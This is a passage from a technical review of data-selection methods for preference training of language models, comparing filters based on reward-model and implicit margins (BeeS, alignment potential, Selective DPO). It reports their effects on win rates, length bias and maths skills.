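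Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested margin-based selection on a model partway through preference training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then used it to generate eight answers to each of 20,000 new prompts. They chose pairs by absolute implicit margin before PairRM, a published reward model, labelled them. This differs from filtering a scored dataset, but it raises the same question of whether to keep large-margin or small-margin pairs.

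Training on the pairs with the smallest margins produced better models than training on random pairs, and training on the pairs with the largest margins produced worse ones. This was true both when choosing one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt and when ranking pairs across prompts. In the second case, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 clearly lowered the win rate. Over three rounds of training, small-margin selection kept improving the model, while random selection improved it for a round or two and then made it worse.

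A low weight explains why large-margin pairs would be useless, but not why they would do harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to pairs it is already confident about. Another possible cause is labels that contradict the model, since PairRM's ranking differed from the model's on 37% to 39% of the pairs in the large-margin sets. At an implicit margin of 2, if 37% of labels contradict the model, the contradicted pairs supply about 81% of the total weight. The result of training on large-margin pairs then depends mostly on whether PairRM's ranking or the language model's is right when the two differ.

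Muldrew and colleagues found that large margins were better. Yang and colleagues point out that this earlier method assumes a model that starts from its original weights and has very few labels.

### Margins from a model that will not be trained

Every implicit margin is zero before DPO begins, so all pairs start with a weight of 0.5. A filter for an ordinary DPO run therefore has to get its implicit margins from somewhere other than the starting model.

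Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 random pairs and used its signed margins to filter data for models that had not yet started DPO. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the DPO losses for each pair, where a low loss means a large positive margin. Huang and colleagues used the starting model's log-probabilities without a reference model.

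| Study | Source of the implicit margin | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The model that continues training | Small absolute implicit margin |
| Huang and colleagues | The starting model, with no reference | Large explicit margin, small absolute implicit margin |
| Deng and colleagues | A small model trained on 2,000 pairs | Large positive margins of both kinds |
| Gao and colleagues | Models trained on the other half of the data | Large positive implicit margin |

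A large positive margin from the model in training means that model has already learned the pair. When the margin comes from a separate model, it indicates that the label is consistent with the other pairs, and the model about to be trained still gives the pair its full weight of 0.5. Keeping pairs with small margins under the model in training is therefore compatible with keeping pairs with large margins under a separate model.

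Deng and colleagues compared signed margins directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 pairs from each part of the margin range, taking explicit margins from a Skywork reward model. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4.

| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Explicit margin, most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
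| Explicit margin, near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Explicit margin, most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both margins combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Near-zero pairs did worse than random ones in all six comparisons, and the most negative pairs did worse still, much as they had in the earlier experiments on reward models. Filtering by absolute margin would mix the most positive pairs with the most negative. On UltraFeedback, the most positive pairs by explicit margin gave a win rate of 91.2%, compared with 25.8% for the most negative.

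Choosing the pairs with the most positive margins did not always beat random selection either. On the Reddit summaries, the pairs with the largest implicit margins did much worse than random ones. On HH-RLHF, the pairs with the largest margins under the Skywork model were no better than random ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that the preferences in this dataset were unfamiliar to that model.

The full set of Reddit summaries also gave a worse model than 2,000 random pairs did. Beating the full dataset is therefore weak evidence that a filter works, because a smaller random sample may do so too.

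### Combining explicit and implicit margins

Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins. Some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative explicit ones, and vice versa. Implicit margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed closely, so a small model can be used instead of a larger one to calculate them.

Their method, called BeeS, turns each margin m into a number between 0 and 1 and combines the numbers:

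p = (m − L) / (U − L), with m capped at L and U

combined score = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

The lower limit L is −2, and U depends on the distribution of margins in the dataset. The invented examples below use U = 6.

| Explicit margin | Implicit margin | p₁ | p₂ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5.2 | −0.4 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
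| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5.2 | −2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A low margin from either source lowers a pair's rank, and a margin of −2 or less nearly always puts the pair at the bottom. The score is useful only for ranking, since it is 0.10 when both margins are zero, while a real preference probability would be 0.5. The formula also assumes that the two sources err independently, so if both favour long answers, it counts the same bias twice.

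Huang and colleagues use the implicit margin in the opposite way. They rank pairs by what they call alignment potential:

|explicit margin| − |implicit margin|

A high score means that the reward model separates the responses widely but the language model does not. The implicit reward comes from SimPO and is β times the average log-probability per token, which avoids implicit margins of zero before training. The implicit margin therefore measures which response has the higher average log-probability per token under the starting model, not what the model has learned from preference training.

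β determines which margin matters more. Suppose pair X has an explicit margin of 4 and an implicit margin of 3 before multiplication by β, while pair Y has margins of 1 and 0.2.

| β | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 0.60 |

The ranking becomes the same as keeping the pairs with the largest explicit margins as β approaches zero, and those with the smallest implicit margins as β grows without limit. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues divided each margin by its standard deviation, then gave the implicit margin a weight between 0.5 and 5. They acknowledge the need to tune this weight as a limitation.

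The absolute values guard against wrong labels. They lower the score of the mislabelled pair described at the start of the report from 11.7 to 0.7. That pair's prompt asked what Zulu soldiers are called, and the correct reply was "No answer" because the passage did not include the name.

Huang and colleagues also prove that training on the pair with the largest gap at each step can reach a given error in less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. But the theorem assumes that the reward is correct. It also defines the gap using signed margins, so the Zulu pair would be among the first to train on. The theorem therefore supports the practical score only where the two margins have the same sign and the explicit one is larger.

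### How much the combined scores gained

Huang and colleagues tested alignment potential on datasets in which ArmoRM, another published reward model, had labelled responses to UltraFeedback prompts. They kept the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with SimPO. Selecting by either margin alone beat a random 40%, and alignment potential did best. It beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's bias toward longer answers. The methods ranked the same when PairRM supplied Llama's labels and when DPO replaced SimPO for Gemma.

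The results were less consistent when the language models also wrote new prompts. The next table again shows length-controlled win rates, here for models that each trained on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts plus 10,000 extra pairs.

| Extra pairs | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More UltraFeedback prompts | 42.7% | 35.8% | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| New prompts, largest explicit margins | 40.0% | 41.1% | 63.3% | 66.8% |
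| New prompts, highest alignment potential | 42.8% | 43.8% | 63.9% | 66.9% |

Selecting data by alignment potential gained eight points over ordinary UltraFeedback prompts in one setting and less than 1.5 in the other three. The comparison does not include a random sample of the new prompts, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the selection and how much from the prompts themselves.

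Deng and colleagues kept a smaller share, about 10% (6,000 pairs). They trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, one with only basic instruction training and the other Meta's finished chat model. They used UltraFeedback and a second dataset with the same prompts but answers written by Llama. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Pairs kept | UltraFeedback, basic model | UltraFeedback, chat model | Llama answers, basic model | Llama answers, chat model |
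|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Largest explicit margins | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| BeeS | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Full dataset | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

BeeS beat random selection by five to ten points, but it beat the better of the two single margins by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. Implicit margins worked better on UltraFeedback, while explicit margins worked better on Llama's own answers. Combining them mainly helps a developer who does not know in advance which will work better.

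The gain over training on the full dataset may shrink with larger models. It was 8.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 6.5 for a Qwen model of similar size, but only 0.2 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Too difficult or wrongly labelled

Gao and colleagues give a different explanation for why filtering helps. They argue that pairs with a high held-out loss are too difficult for the model, and that training on them is harmful even when their labels are correct. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback.

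| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

The DPO figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. A more controlled experiment used the same settings throughout, including a learning rate tuned for ordinary DPO. Dropping the difficult pairs still helped all four language models on both datasets. Sorting the remaining pairs from easy to difficult made little further difference.

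Several results support the idea that difficulty is a stable property of a pair. Models from different families learned the same 300 test pairs in a similar order, even when they trained on different samples. On a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues conclude that larger models can learn from harder pairs.

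Labelling errors could produce the same results. A pair with a reversed label contradicts the rest of the data, so every model would learn it late, and a larger model may be less affected by such pairs. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs and found that performance still declined. But as with the audits described earlier, reversing labels helps only if most of them are wrong, so performance could decline even if errors were common. They also note that the harm was greater on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on the smaller dataset, which has a reputation for quality.

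Deng and colleagues' training curves also make it unlikely that the models lacked the capacity to learn difficult pairs. Training loss fell as fast on pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the most positive, and more slowly on pairs with margins near zero. A model can therefore easily fit pairs whose labels contradict the reward margin when it trains only on them. Some of this may be memorisation, but it suggests that many "difficult" pairs conflict with the rest of the data rather than being hard to understand. A developer who discards them may be removing subtle judgements and minority preferences along with mistakes.

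### When the selector, labeller and judge overlap

A filter based on explicit margins keeps the pairs on which the reward model's preferences are strongest. If the test judge has similar preferences, the trained model's win rate will rise even where those preferences have little to do with quality. Comparing the filter with a random sample does not remove the problem, because random pairs reflect the same preferences less strongly.

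| Study | Labels | Selection | Main judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | PairRM | Language model | PairRM and GPT-4 |
| Huang and colleagues | Mostly ArmoRM | The reward model that labelled the data, and the language model | GPT-4 |
| Deng and colleagues, UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Skywork and a small language model | GPT-4 |
| Gao and colleagues, UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Language models | ArmoRM in the analysis, GPT-4 in the final tests |

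The overlap is most direct in the work of Yang and colleagues, where PairRM both supplied the labels and judged the results, so they added GPT-4 as an outside check. The two evaluations sometimes differed on details. When they varied how many labels to collect in each round, equal rounds had the highest win rate under PairRM (19.6%) and larger early rounds had the highest under GPT-4 (13.5%), although the differences were small.

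Huang and colleagues took the explicit margins from the same reward model that labelled the pairs, so a margin's sign could not reveal a labelling mistake. Deng and colleagues used a separate reward model, so a margin's sign can differ from the label. But a GPT-4 model judged the answers, and GPT-4 had also rated the original UltraFeedback responses. Selecting the clearest pairs may therefore partly train a model to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

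### Length and lost skills

Large implicit margins can reflect length, because the margin adds up log-probability changes over all the tokens in a response, so longer responses can produce larger values. Dividing by length does not fully solve the problem. In one pair from Huang and colleagues, one response is the single digit "1", the other is an answer with a sentence of explanation, and the implicit margin is 6.3. The average for "1" depends on very few tokens, while the other average includes many that are easy to predict. Yang and colleagues found that normalising by length greatly changed the ranking across prompts but did not produce better models.

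Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer answers, which account for roughly 30% of its apparent gain over DPO. Its advantage in raw win rate was 16.4 points for Mistral and 9.8 for Llama, but 12.0 and 6.7 after length control. BeeS did not have this problem in a three-round experiment that kept 5,000 of 20,000 pairs per round. With the chat model, BeeS had a length-controlled win rate of 48.5%, compared with 44.5% for training on all the pairs, and its answers were slightly shorter.

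A filter can also remove most of the examples of a skill. Gao and colleagues found that mathematics questions were often among the difficult pairs. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, Selective DPO scored below ordinary DPO for all four language models.

| Model | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.4% | 43.7% |

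Part of Mistral's loss came from formatting, because the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised its score to 28.6%. AlpacaEval 2 would not have revealed the loss, because it measures which answers a judge prefers on general requests. None of these filters has a term for coverage, so any of them can discard most of a topic's pairs if those pairs score badly.

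### Setting the cut-off

The best share of pairs to keep depends on the model, the dataset and the training settings. Deng and colleagues point out that a smaller β lets pairs with wide margins keep contributing, as the table of weights above shows. With β = 0.01, the chat model trained on 3,000 pairs chosen by BeeS did about as well as one trained on the full 60,000. But a small β also lets the model move further from its reference. Other runs with the same β used 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with large explicit or implicit margins. In those runs, some answers became repetitive or meaningless, and win rates fell by more than ten points.

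Two methods set their cut-offs from the data. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reduces the influence of pairs whose reward gap exceeds a threshold, which it sets at a percentile of the gaps before training. The 95th percentile suited a dataset with small gaps and the 99.9th one with large gaps. Using the 99.9th percentile on the small-gap data sharply lowered performance and led to repetitive text. *P²-DPO* (2026), a method for vision-language models, keeps the central 95% of pairs by the reference model's log-probability margin.

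Neither method repeats the 2024 and 2025 comparisons between large and small margins. In the closest recent test, Oh and colleagues compared random and active selection of pairs before labelling and found no consistent gain from active selection. They report results over several random seeds and have released their code and settings. The filters for scored datasets need similar checks, especially where one beats another by less than a point. A fair test would give the random sample the same number of pairs and training steps as the filtered set, and include some tasks whose answers do not depend on a judge's preferences.
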